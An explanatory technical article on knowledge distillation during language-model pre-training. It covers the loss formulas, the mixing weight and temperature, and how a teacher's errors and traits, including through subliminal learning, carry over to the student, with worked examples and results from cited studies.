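# Distilling a large language model into a smaller one during pre-training, and whether the teacher's behaviours and errors carry over

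## What pre-training distillation is, and how it differs from training on a teacher's answers

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger network, the teacher. Pre-training distillation does this during the first and longest stage of making a language model. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. In pre-training distillation, the student trains on the same kind of text, but at each position it also learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible next words. Developers do this because small models are cheap to run and the teacher's probabilities carry more information per word than the text alone.

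Many people know distillation as post-training distillation, in which a company collects a strong chatbot's answers to a few hundred thousand questions, then fine-tunes a smaller, already pre-trained model on those answers. Pre-training distillation shares some of the same mathematics, but the student gets its information from the teacher in a different form. It is therefore risky to use evidence about one procedure to judge whether a teacher's mistakes and habits end up in the student under the other.

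### From text to a loss

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position in a text the model produces one raw score, a logit, for each token in that vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it with a temperature τ that divides the logits first:

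p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The temperature is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, but the ranking of the tokens by probability stays the same.

Training usually measures how wrong the model's probabilities are with cross-entropy. For a target distribution q and a model distribution p, cross-entropy is −Σ q_i log p_i, which for a given q is lowest when p matches q. In ordinary pre-training, the target is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token, so the sum reduces to −log p for that one token. The average of this over the text is the language-modelling loss, L_lm.

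Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is closely related to cross-entropy. It equals Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i) and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that cross-entropy against the teacher equals the teacher's entropy (its built-in uncertainty) plus the KL divergence from teacher to student. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is called "forward" KL when the teacher's probabilities are the weights, as here, and "reverse" KL when the student's are.

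Averaged over the text, forward KL gives the usual distillation loss, L_kd. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, combine the two losses like this:

L = (1 − α)·L_lm + α·L_kd

The mixing weight α ranges from 0 (ordinary pre-training) to 1 (pure distillation). *Strong Teacher Not Needed* (Lu and Liu, 2026) uses the same formula, as does most work on pre-training distillation.

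Developers handle temperature less uniformly. Hinton and colleagues applied the same temperature τ to teacher and student, and multiplied the distillation term by τ² because its gradients otherwise shrink as τ grows. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) reports that in language-model pre-training, developers more typically apply the temperature only to the teacher's logits, while preparing the targets. Lu and Liu leave τ at 1, where the two approaches are equivalent.

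### The capital of Australia

Suppose the training text contains the words "The capital of Australia is", followed by "Canberra". Suppose also that the teacher is a bit confused about this, as plenty of people are, and gives Sydney a probability of 0.50, Canberra 0.40, Melbourne 0.08 and all other tokens together 0.02. (The numbers are invented.) The student's target at this position then depends on the method:

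| Method | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training (α = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distillation on probabilities (α = 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One sampled teacher answer | 1 in 50% of draws | 1 in 40% of draws | 1 in 8% of draws | 1 in 2% of draws |
| Teacher's most likely answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary pre-training gives the right answer here because the text happens to be right. Another web page in the corpus may well have "Sydney" in the same place, and the student will train on that page too. For this reason, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) treats ordinary pre-training as a kind of distillation in which the teacher is the implicit distribution behind the data and each document is one sample from it. The comparison is therefore between two imperfect sources, the corpus and a model.

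Under pure distillation, a student that copies the teacher's four numbers exactly has a distillation loss of zero. Its cross-entropy against the teacher is about 0.99 (in natural logarithms, counting "other" as one token), which is the teacher's own entropy. A student that gives 0.97 to Canberra, the correct answer, and 0.01 to each of the rest has a language-modelling loss of only 0.03. But its distillation loss is about 1.78, and training on that loss will push it away from the correct answer. With α at 0.5, the two targets average to 0.70 for Canberra and 0.25 for Sydney, so how much of a teacher's error survives in the long run depends heavily on the mixing weight.

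Changing the temperature doesn't correct the teacher's error, because Sydney remains more likely than Canberra. At τ = 2 the teacher's distribution flattens to roughly 0.40 for Sydney and 0.36 for Canberra, and at τ = 0.5 it sharpens to 0.60 and 0.38.

Sampled answers are made of single tokens, or hard labels, but over many draws they average out to the soft labels. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled sequences give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But a student that sees only one answer per question sees either Sydney or Canberra, with nothing to indicate that the other was nearly as likely.

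Taking the teacher's most likely answer is worse for this particular fact. The teacher gave the truth a probability of 0.40, but the target now gives it none and puts all the probability on a wrong answer. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, used the most likely answer as an approximation in machine translation. They looked for the teacher's most probable whole sentence with beam search, which keeps several promising partial outputs as it goes. For German to English, they reported that the single sentence they found held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. The method still worked well, probably because translation requires only one good sentence.

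He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, sorted trivia questions by the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter teacher's distribution at the first token of the answer. The more uncertain the teacher was, the less probability it gave the correct token. For the most uncertain fifth of the facts, with α at 0.5, the push toward the right answer fell to about half of what ordinary training supplies. The reduction is smaller in the Canberra example. When a student starts with almost no probability on Canberra, the push is proportional to the target, so it drops from 1 to 0.70.

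Soft labels also carry a great deal of true information that the training examples lack. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training set. The student still learned something about 3s, because the teacher's probabilities showed which 2s and 8s looked a little like a 3. After the researchers corrected a single bias term, the student correctly classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Soft labels can also carry unwanted information, and this result looks related to subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait.

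### The two routes compared

Pre-training and post-training distillation differ in who wrote the text the student trains on. In pre-training distillation, people wrote most of it, and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each position. If a document names Canberra as Australia's capital but the teacher assigns a higher probability to "Sydney", the next prediction is still based on text that says "Canberra". In post-training distillation, the teacher writes the responses. If it writes "Sydney", the rest of the answer follows from that, perhaps with a sentence about the Opera House and the seat of government, and the student trains on all of it.

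Soft labels also provide more information per token. A teacher's answer gives one token at each position, while a full soft label gives a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Storing all of this is impractical. Peng and colleagues calculated that complete logits for 100 billion tokens would take up 58.6 petabytes. In practice, developers truncate or sample. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Google DeepMind, describes sampling 256 logits per token from a vocabulary of 262,000, which is about 0.1% of the entries but still 255 more candidates than an answer provides.

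Pre-training distillation also uses far more data than post-training on a teacher's answers. Google's earlier report, *Gemma 2* (2024), describes distilling a 2-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens and a 9-billion-parameter student on 8 trillion. By comparison, Thinking Machines fine-tuned a pre-trained 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 prompts with teacher-written solutions, and called that a large run. Even at ten thousand tokens per solution, that would be 4 billion tokens, five hundred times fewer than the smaller Gemma 2 student was trained on. In pre-training distillation, the teacher therefore influences the student throughout pre-training, including while it learns grammar.

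Matching probabilities token by token limits the choice of teacher. The teacher must cut text into the same tokens as the student, which He and colleagues call being vocabulary-compatible. The developer also needs the teacher's logits, which in practice means owning the teacher or having downloaded its weights. Post-training distillation needs neither. As Song and Zheng note, a student can learn from teacher-written text without access to the full distribution, so a chat service that returns only words is enough. Researchers are working on the vocabulary problem. *Offline Cross-Tokenizer Distillation on a UTF-8 Byte Clock at Zero Teacher VRAM* (2026) reports distilling from three larger teachers across different tokenizers, although its student had 87 million parameters and each run used only about 10 million training tokens, far below Gemma's scale.

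The teacher in pre-training distillation used to be, usually, a base model, which has only been pre-trained, while the teacher in post-training distillation was a finished chat model. Lu and Liu's experiments still follow this pattern: they pre-trained 24 teachers and gave none of them chat training. But He and colleagues report that developers increasingly use post-trained models as teachers on ordinary text. They used chat-tuned teachers to train 1-billion-parameter students. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others had already seen 4 trillion tokens and went through mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall in the students that started from scratch. In mid-training it improved reasoning, but factual recall was worse than in students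 trained on the text alone. The choice of teacher probably matters even more for whether faults carry over, because a chat model, unlike a base model, has also been trained to behave in particular ways.

In pre-training distillation, the student is probably most exposed to faults that affect the teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary documents, such as wrong facts like the Sydney example, skewed associations between groups and traits, and misplaced confidence. As long as α is below 1, the student also learns from the text itself, which partly corrects these faults. A habit that appears only in conversation, such as flattering the user, is less likely to show up on a page about Australian geography, although a chat-tuned teacher might still shift the probabilities slightly in ways that are hard to see.

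Post-training distillation passes on the teacher's behaviour directly, because the student trains on complete answers, including their tone, refusals and errors. The student can also pick up the teacher's style without its accuracy. Thinking Machines cites 2023 work by Gudibande and colleagues in which students imitated a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. One advantage of training on answers is that a person or another model can read them first. The Gemma 2 team filtered its synthetic data to remove unsafe outputs and examples in which a model gives the wrong name for itself. Developers routinely filter pre-training documents too, but this doesn't check the teacher's probabilities, and 2 trillion sets of probabilities are too many for people to read.

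### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, which sits between the two routes, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) proposed it to fix a mismatch in the older methods. A student trained only on text by people or by its teacher never practises continuing from its own mistakes, but in use it has to continue from its own words, so small errors can compound. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning theory that if the student's error rate at each step is ε on the expert's examples, its total error over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case.

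Agarwal and colleagues tested students of 77 million to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. On-policy training improved the students about twice as much as earlier distillation methods (2.1 times as much on summarisation, 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic). All the students had already been pre-trained and fine-tuned, because the method requires a student that can write passable text. It therefore can't replace pre-training from random weights.

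Thinking Machines' version uses reverse KL. A token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. In the Canberra example, the well-informed student writes "Canberra" 97% of the time, and that answer scores log 0.40 − log 0.97, or about −0.89. "Sydney", which it writes 1% of the time, scores about +3.9. Training therefore discourages the right answer and strongly encourages the wrong one, so letting the student write the text does not protect it when the teacher has a fact wrong.

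A subtler problem is that the teacher scores each token given everything before it, including the student's mistakes. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and misses that they melt. The teacher penalises the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which is entirely predictable by then. Song and Zheng caution more generally that even a capable teacher can mislead after an erroneous start.

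Like pre-training distillation, the method needs the teacher's probabilities and normally a shared vocabulary. Its scale is closer to that of post-training, with about 77,000 prompts in Thinking Machines' main run.

### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" is confusing in this literature because it has two unrelated meanings. Peng and colleagues call logits online if the developer records them while the teacher is being pre-trained, and offline if they come from a finished teacher. Recording them during the teacher's pre-training saves a separate pass over the corpus, but the student then learns from a half-trained teacher, with whatever errors it had at that point.

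Other authors, including He and colleagues, call distillation online when a finished teacher runs alongside the student during training and computes its probabilities as needed. *Offline Cross-Tokenizer Distillation on a UTF-8 Byte Clock at Zero Teacher VRAM* uses the word the same way. In this usage, the alternative is to compute the logits beforehand and store them. The choice depends mostly on the time and computing resources each method needs. *FastDraft* (2024), which trains small models to draft text for larger ones, found that storing only the most significant logits in advance cut fine-tuning time by a factor of six to nine with no noticeable loss of quality.

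From here on, "online logits" has only Peng and colleagues' meaning. A "live teacher" is a finished teacher that runs during the student's training, and "offline logits" are stored logits from a finished teacher. Both can supply exactly the same logits, so the choice between them should not affect which faults the student inherits, except through any truncation needed for storage. "On-policy" is a separate distinction about who wrote the text.

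### A short history

Hinton and colleagues named distillation in 2015, and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version that compressed a group of models into one. Their experiments were on images and speech. In 2016 Kim and Rush applied the method to text generation, training a translation student that ran ten times faster than its teacher and lost little quality. Researchers later distilled BERT, a Google model that learned a great deal about language by filling in missing words but could not chat. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a student distilled during pre-training that was 40% smaller than BERT and kept 97% of its score on a set of language-understanding tests. The student was built from every second layer of the teacher, and starting from random weights instead lowered its score by 3.69 points, more than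 removing any single part of the loss did. TinyBERT, MobileBERT and MiniLM followed. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, attention moved to post-training distillation, because anyone could collect a chatbot's answers. Peng and colleagues name Alpaca as the first public model made from ChatGPT's answers. Pre-training distillation returned in 2024 with students of billions of parameters, in Gemma 2, Apple's foundation models and Nvidia's Minitron, and Google extended it to every size of Gemma 3 in 2025. A single model family can also combine all the routes. Gemma 2's smaller models learned from a teacher's probabilities in pre-training, and their post-training added teacher-written answers and on-policy distillation, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which stage introduced a particular fault.

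## Theory: what a student that matches its teacher should inherit

If a student had unlimited capacity and text, its loss function alone would determine what it learns from the teacher. No real student does, but the calculation is short and gives a baseline for judging the experiments.

### One training step

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the model changes. For the student's logits, the gradient turns out to be very simple. Call the target probabilities q and the student's probabilities p, so that the loss at one position is −Σ q_i log p_i. By the definition of softmax, log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The derivative of this with respect to the logit z_k is 1 − p_k when i = k, and −p_k for every other i. Adding up these terms with the weights q_i, which sum to 1, gives

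∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

A training step moves each logit against its gradient, so a token's logit rises if the student gives that token less probability than the target does, and falls if it gives more. The derivation works for both hard and soft labels. Under the mixed loss, the target q_k is (1 − α)·y_k + α·t_k, where t_k is the teacher's probability and y_k is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others.

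The well-informed student in the Canberra example assigns a probability of 0.97 to Canberra and 0.01 to Sydney. On text that says Canberra, ordinary pre-training produces a gradient of −0.03 for Canberra, which raises its probability slightly. The teacher assigns 0.40 to Canberra and 0.50 to Sydney, so pure distillation produces gradients of 0.97 − 0.40 = +0.57 for Canberra and 0.01 − 0.50 = −0.49 for Sydney, which lower Canberra's probability and raise Sydney's. The distillation gradients reach zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

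### Where training ends up

The same context usually appears many times in a large corpus, with different continuations. Let d_i be the share of those appearances in which token i comes next. Averaged over all of them, the student's target is the mixture m = (1 − α)·d + α·t, and its average loss is the cross-entropy against m, up to a constant. As before, minimising cross-entropy means minimising KL divergence, here from m to p, which is zero only when p = m. An unlimited student therefore ends at

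p* = (1 − α)·d + α·t

Subtracting d from both sides gives p* − d = α·(t − d), so the student inherits a fraction α of every gap between the teacher and the text.

If the text always names Canberra, α = 0.9 puts Canberra just ahead, with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.46 against 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 for Sydney. At α = 1 the text has no weight and the student reproduces the teacher's mistake, with Sydney at 0.50 and Canberra at 0.40. The order flips at α = 10/11, or about 0.91. With a more confident teacher, it flips at a much lower α. If the teacher gave Sydney 0.90 and Canberra 0.05, Sydney would win at any α above 0.54. Errors in the text also lower the threshold. With the original teacher, if a fifth of the documents name Sydney, α = 0.9 is enough to put Sydney ahead, 0.47 to 0.44.

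The probabilities matter as well as their ranking. A student that gives Canberra a probability of 0.46 and Sydney 0.45 always answers Canberra if it picks its most likely token, but answers Sydney 45% of the time if it samples from its probabilities. The same formula means that the student inherits a fraction α of the correction when the text is wrong and the teacher is right. Finding the α that gives the most capable student requires training runs.

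### Random and systematic errors

The formula treats each context separately, but a real student generalises. It uses many of the same weights for "The capital of Australia is" and "Australia's capital city,". Suppose the teacher gives Canberra too little probability after some phrasings and too much after others. The student will probably learn something close to the average rather than a separate probability for each phrasing, so the errors largely cancel. If the teacher gives Sydney too much probability after every phrasing, averaging doesn't remove the error.

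This cancelling depends on the student's limited capacity. A trained teacher always gives the same probabilities for the same context, so even its random errors are fixed. A student with unlimited capacity would copy them all, but a smaller one has to average some of them out.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, modelled the systematic case with three small neural networks representing the truth, the teacher and the student. The true function depends on a hidden factor that the teacher can't represent. They proved that making this factor stronger has no effect on the student's training or its distance from the teacher, but steadily increases the student's distance from the truth. When the student imitates perfectly, the difference between the two distances is exactly the teacher's error. A developer who watches only the distillation loss would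 therefore think the run had succeeded. Comparing the two distances also helps explain why a student is far from the truth, since a student that is close to the teacher has a bad teacher, while one that is also far from the teacher is probably too small.

The specific probabilities in a teacher's soft labels clearly matter, because distillation helps much more than label smoothing. In label smoothing, developers take a little probability from the correct answer and spread it evenly over the wrong ones, which discourages overconfidence. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With a tenth of the teacher's training data, a student trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy. Smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5. With all the data, smoothing added 0.5 points and distillation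 added 2.1. If soft labels worked mainly as smoothing, the details of the teacher's errors would hardly matter, but a student that benefits from the teacher's specific probabilities is also exposed to whatever is wrong with them.

### Why a biased teacher can still help

Statisticians split prediction error into bias, which remains however much data there is, and variance, which comes from a limited sample. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) applied this split to the distillation loss. The training text is noisy because it supplies only one next token at each position. The teacher's probabilities don't have this noise, but they may be biased.

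A toy calculation shows how the two trade off. Suppose that across all possible documents 80% say Canberra, and that a student has seen n of them. The share of Canberra in its sample has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / n = 0.16/n. If the teacher's probability is off by b, the expected squared error of the mixture is (1 − α)²·0.16/n + α²·b², which is smallest at

α = (0.16/n) / (0.16/n + b²)

The confused teacher gives Canberra 0.40, so b² is also 0.16 and the best α is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 after one document and 0.1 after nine. For a better teacher that gives Canberra 0.75, the best α is 0.86 after ten documents and still 0.5 after 64. Real students share what they learn across contexts, so nobody could set α this way, but in general a student gains less from a biased teacher the more text it has.

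Lanzillotta and colleagues' image experiments fit this. They compared distillation with training on ordinary labels across six datasets, using teachers that had learned from a much larger collection of images. On 8,144 pictures of cars, the distilled student scored 73.8% and the student trained on labels scored 70.2%, even though the teacher scored only 55.0%. On 75,750 pictures of food, the largest dataset, the distilled student scored 75.1% and the student trained on labels scored 81.8%. The food teacher was more accurate than the car teacher, at 70.8%, so the amount of data is a more likely explanation for the reversal than the quality of the teacher.

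Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, extended the account to language models. They proved upper bounds on a distilled student's expected loss on new text. One of them, with α for the mixing weight, is:

expected loss ≤ training loss + √(2·ΣV_t/N · log(|Θ|/δ)) + (2C/3N)·log(|Θ|/δ) + (4Mα/T)·Σ_t E[TV_t]

N is the number of training sequences and T is the number of tokens in each. V_t measures how much a single token can change the expected loss on average, and C measures the most it can change it. Θ is the set of possible students, which is assumed to be finite in this version of the bound, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. M is the largest loss any student can have on one token. TV_t is the total variation distance between the teacher's distribution and the true one at position t, or half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.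 It is 0.60 in the Canberra example if the text always has Canberra at that position.

The two middle terms shrink as N grows. The last term, the teacher's bias, doesn't depend on N. It is zero for ordinary pre-training and grows in proportion to α. Rawat and colleagues also show that the V_t terms shrink as α rises. Distillation should therefore help if it reduces variance by more than it increases bias.

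The bound is better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. The models in the experiments had a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so M must be at least about 12.5, the loss from giving every token equal probability. With the paper's α of 0.667 and a modest distance of 0.1, the bias term alone is about 3.3, which is more than the ordinary model's entire loss of 1.87 on held-out text.

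Rawat and colleagues pre-trained students of 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 545 billion tokens, using a weaker teacher of 1.5 billion parameters for distillation. The teacher averaged 42.56 on 28 tasks. A student trained without the teacher averaged 47.32, while one distilled throughout training averaged 44.39, so distilling from a weak teacher throughout made the student worse. A student distilled for only the first 36,000 of 208,000 steps and then trained on text alone averaged 47.94.

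They also sorted articles in a summarisation test by how well the teacher handled them. After 36,000 steps, the distilled student scored higher than the ordinary one on the easy articles (6.76 against 6.15 for word overlap) and lower on the hard ones (0.58 against 0.71). By the end, the student that had switched to plain text was ahead on both, but only barely on the hard ones. This pattern is what the theory predicts for a teacher whose bias is concentrated in difficult material. Once α drops to 0, the unlimited student does best by matching the text, so the teacher's errors should fade with further training. But the experiment measured general ability, so it can't show whether any particular error faded.

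One result shows that a student learns to match its training targets, even where they differ from the teacher's own predictions. The student distilled throughout training predicted the next token correctly more often than its teacher (58.5% against 57.7%), but its loss on held-out text was worse (2.07 against 1.95). This is probably because the researchers had flattened the teacher's distribution, by an amount equivalent to τ = 4 as they define it, so the student learned to spread probability more evenly than the teacher did.

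### Correcting the bias instead of copying it

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, studied how direct matching spreads bias and proposed a different way to use the teacher. In their setting the teacher learns from examples with known answers, while the student has to make predictions on inputs without answers, which may come from a different distribution. Direct matching trains the student on the teacher's predictions. In their method, the teacher predicts the student's errors instead:

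1. The student makes predictions on the examples with known answers, and the researcher computes its errors.
2. The teacher trains afresh to predict those errors.
3. The teacher estimates the errors on the student's own inputs, and the student adjusts to reduce them.
4. The cycle repeats until the student stops changing.

If a teacher always outputs half the correct value, a student that matches it learns 0.5 when the correct value is 1. With the new method, the teacher instead estimates the student's remaining error, and the student adds that estimate to its current value. The teacher's estimates are still half what they should be, so a student that starts at 0 moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and so on toward 1. The teacher's bias slows the student's progress but doesn't change the value it approaches.

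Yamamoto and Wainwright make this precise for regression, the prediction of numbers. They show that both methods have the same kind of noise when the teacher is linear, meaning that its predictions are weighted sums of the answers it learned from. The methods differ in bias. Matching lets the teacher distort the entire function that the student is trying to learn, whereas the residual method's bias comes only from the part of the true function that the student can't represent and from the student's remaining error. Yamamoto and Wainwright also construct a family of problems in which the matching student keeps a constant error however large the sample is, even when its own regularisation is set optimally, while the residual student's error falls toward zero at the fastest rate that any method can guarantee.

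That is a worst case, and matching is sometimes the better method. In a test on photographs of ten kinds of object, the researchers blurred or pixelated the student's images to different degrees. Matching did slightly better than the residual method when the images were lightly degraded, but the residual method did better when they were heavily degraded. Its advantage was clearest with a teacher deliberately limited to four units in its first hidden layer.

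They didn't test language models, and retraining a teacher of many billions of parameters at every round would take a great deal of compute. A student in pre-training also has an advantage over their matching student, because the text supplies a known next token at every position. But a fraction α of the bias remains, according to the mixture formula.

### When teacher and student share starting weights

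In the account so far, the student learns from the teacher only about the contexts it trains on. This doesn't explain subliminal learning, in which the student picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the phenomenon in 2025 and proved a theorem that offers an explanation. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the theorem in a few lines.

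Let the teacher and student start with identical weights, and suppose that training on some trait has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step to close that difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with Δ shows whether the student has moved toward the teacher:

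Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves partly toward the teacher unless Δ has no effect on the outputs the student is matching. The argument holds for any input, including number sequences or random noise. If the teacher's shift came from a single gradient step on the trait, the student's step also lowers the loss on the trait or leaves it unchanged.

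The assumptions are strict. Both models must have the same architecture and starting weights, and the teacher must stay close to those weights. The guarantee also covers only the student's first small step, while real training takes many thousands of steps and J changes during them.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment lasts. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a small network with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on digits or labels, it correctly classified 55.3% of test digits on average over 100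 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, the researchers compared the student's distillation gradient with the gradient that would have taught it digits. The two had a positive cosine on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. To test whether this slight alignment mattered, they removed the part of each update that pointed toward better digit classification. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. The alignment therefore caused the learning, at least in this network. A method called liminal training, which weakens the alignment early in training but does not remove it, left accuracy at 49.0%.

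Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain how such a weak signal can add up. They split each update into a part that always points toward the teacher's task and two disturbances, one from the gradual change in J and one from the teacher's other training examples. The disturbances can be larger than the useful part on any single step, but over many steps they should cancel while the useful part accumulates. This assumes that the disturbances average to zero, which is plausible for wide networks.

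The effect has limits even with shared starting weights. Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher moved further from the starting point, the student at first learned more and then less. In a test closer to ordinary distillation, they trained a network to classify digits and clothing, then trained a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the uncorrupted network and matched only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. A very narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, passed on practically none. A language model uses the same vocabulary outputs for every subject, so its faults may be harder to isolate, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

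Most pre-training distillation falls outside the theorem, because the student is smaller than the teacher and starts from random weights. In Li and colleagues' digit experiment, students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy, while students with different ones reached 9.5%, about the level of guessing. They conclude that shared starting weights are necessary, which is probably too strong, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between language models that don't share them. The theorem gives one set of conditions that guarantee that a trait begins to pass to the student, but it doesn't rule out transfer when those conditions aren't met.

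### What a small student leaves out

A student much smaller than its teacher can't match the mixture p* in every context. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple binary classifier, where a low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge it can represent. The theorem doesn't show which of a large language model's facts or habits such a student would learn.

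The distillation loss is an average, so each context counts in proportion to how often it appears. If the words "The capital of Australia is" come up once in ten million tokens, a student that doesn't copy the teacher's error there adds only about 0.0000002 to its average loss. Failing to copy a habit that affects every tenth sentence would raise the loss far more. This suggests that common faults pass to the student more readily than rare ones, and that rare truths are also less likely to pass than common ones. A rare fault could still pass to the student as a side effect if it depends on the same weights as something common and useful.

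Students can differ from their teachers for reasons other than capacity. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) describes students of exactly the teacher's size that agreed with it on only 95% of the data they had trained on, when 50,000 of those examples were synthetic images. The optimiser had failed to find a solution that matched the teacher. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) reports that students systematically exaggerate the teacher's confidence, even when the two are the same size. If that carried over to the Canberra example, a student trained by pure distillation could give Sydney a higher probability than the teacher's 0.50.

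## Controlled training runs: logits, loss and schedule

Peng and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, carried out an unusually broad set of training runs to find which α, loss and learning-rate schedule make a real student most capable, since the mixture formula doesn't show this. They changed one setting at a time. Their students did best when most of the training signal came from the teacher, which according to the formula is also when a student inherits most of the teacher's errors.

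### The basic experiment

The teacher was GLM-4-9B, a finished model with 9 billion parameters. The student had 1.9 billion parameters and started from random weights. It trained on 100 billion tokens by pure distillation (α = 1) at a temperature of 1. A baseline student trained with the same settings on the language-modelling loss alone.

Models this small still score close to guessing on some tests after pre-training, so the researchers trained both students further on a mix of 10 billion tokens of instruction data (requests paired with good answers) and 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This second stage used only the language-modelling loss, which means every score in the study comes from a student whose final stage of training did not involve the teacher.

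The study averages scores on eight tests. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA test common sense in English, and C3 tests reading comprehension in Chinese. MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, KBQA consists of factual questions in Chinese, and GSM8k consists of school-level maths problems. The distilled student averaged 38.3 and the baseline 37.7, a relative gain of 1.6%. Nearly half of the gain came from GSM8k, where the score rose from 8.6 to 10.8. Scores on PIQA, MMLU and KBQA fell slightly.

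### The choice of loss, and an accidental measure of noise

With α still at 1, Peng and colleagues compared three distillation losses. KL divergence gave an average of 38.7, 2.6% above the baseline. Negative log-likelihood, their name for cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, gave 38.3, as in the first experiment. Mean squared error gave 34.9, 7.6% below the baseline.

The failure of squared error is probably real. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter students from scratch with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The language-modelling loss was 2.75 with forward KL, 2.81 with ordinary training, 3.37 with reverse KL and 5.38 with squared error. Squared error likely does badly because its gradient for each token's logit is multiplied by the student's own probability for that token. An untrained student gives every token a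 probability of around 1 in 100,000, so the push toward the right token is tiny.

KL divergence and negative log-likelihood have the same gradient at every step, so apart from rounding and chance, the two runs should have produced the same student. Their scores differed by about 0.4 points. Two runs of the same recipe may simply vary by that much, which is a simpler explanation than Peng and colleagues' view that the difference is real, though they note that negative log-likelihood did better on the harder exams. The paper gives one result per setting and no error bars, so this accidental repeat is a useful guide to the noise in its other results, including the first experiment's gain of only 0.6 points.

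### Mixing weight and temperature

Peng and colleagues then varied α and kept everything else fixed:

| α | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 |
| 0.1 | 37.7 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 |
| 0.6 | 38.3 |
| 0.7 | 38.8 |
| 0.8 | 38.5 |
| 0.9 | 39.1 |
| 0.95 | 38.7 |
| 1 | 38.3 |

The best distillation weight was 0.9, and the researchers conclude that about 10% of language-modelling loss helps. But the scores fall from 0.7 to 0.8, rise at 0.9 and then fall again, and these changes are about as large as the likely noise. The table supports the broader claim that distillation helps somewhat when its weight is high but has no effect when it is low.

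The best α also depends on other settings, which changing one setting at a time can't reveal. Anshumann and colleagues varied both α and how much they raised the learning rate on tokens that are hard for the teacher to predict. The best α was 0.8 with no increase, 0.7 with a moderate increase and 0.9 with the largest. Pure distillation came last in two of the three comparisons. Lu and Liu partly addressed this problem by trying six values of α for every pair of teacher and student, with a baseline that used the same data order and random seed.

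These results give developers who only want high test scores no reason to choose a low α, even though a low α would limit the errors the student inherits from the teacher.

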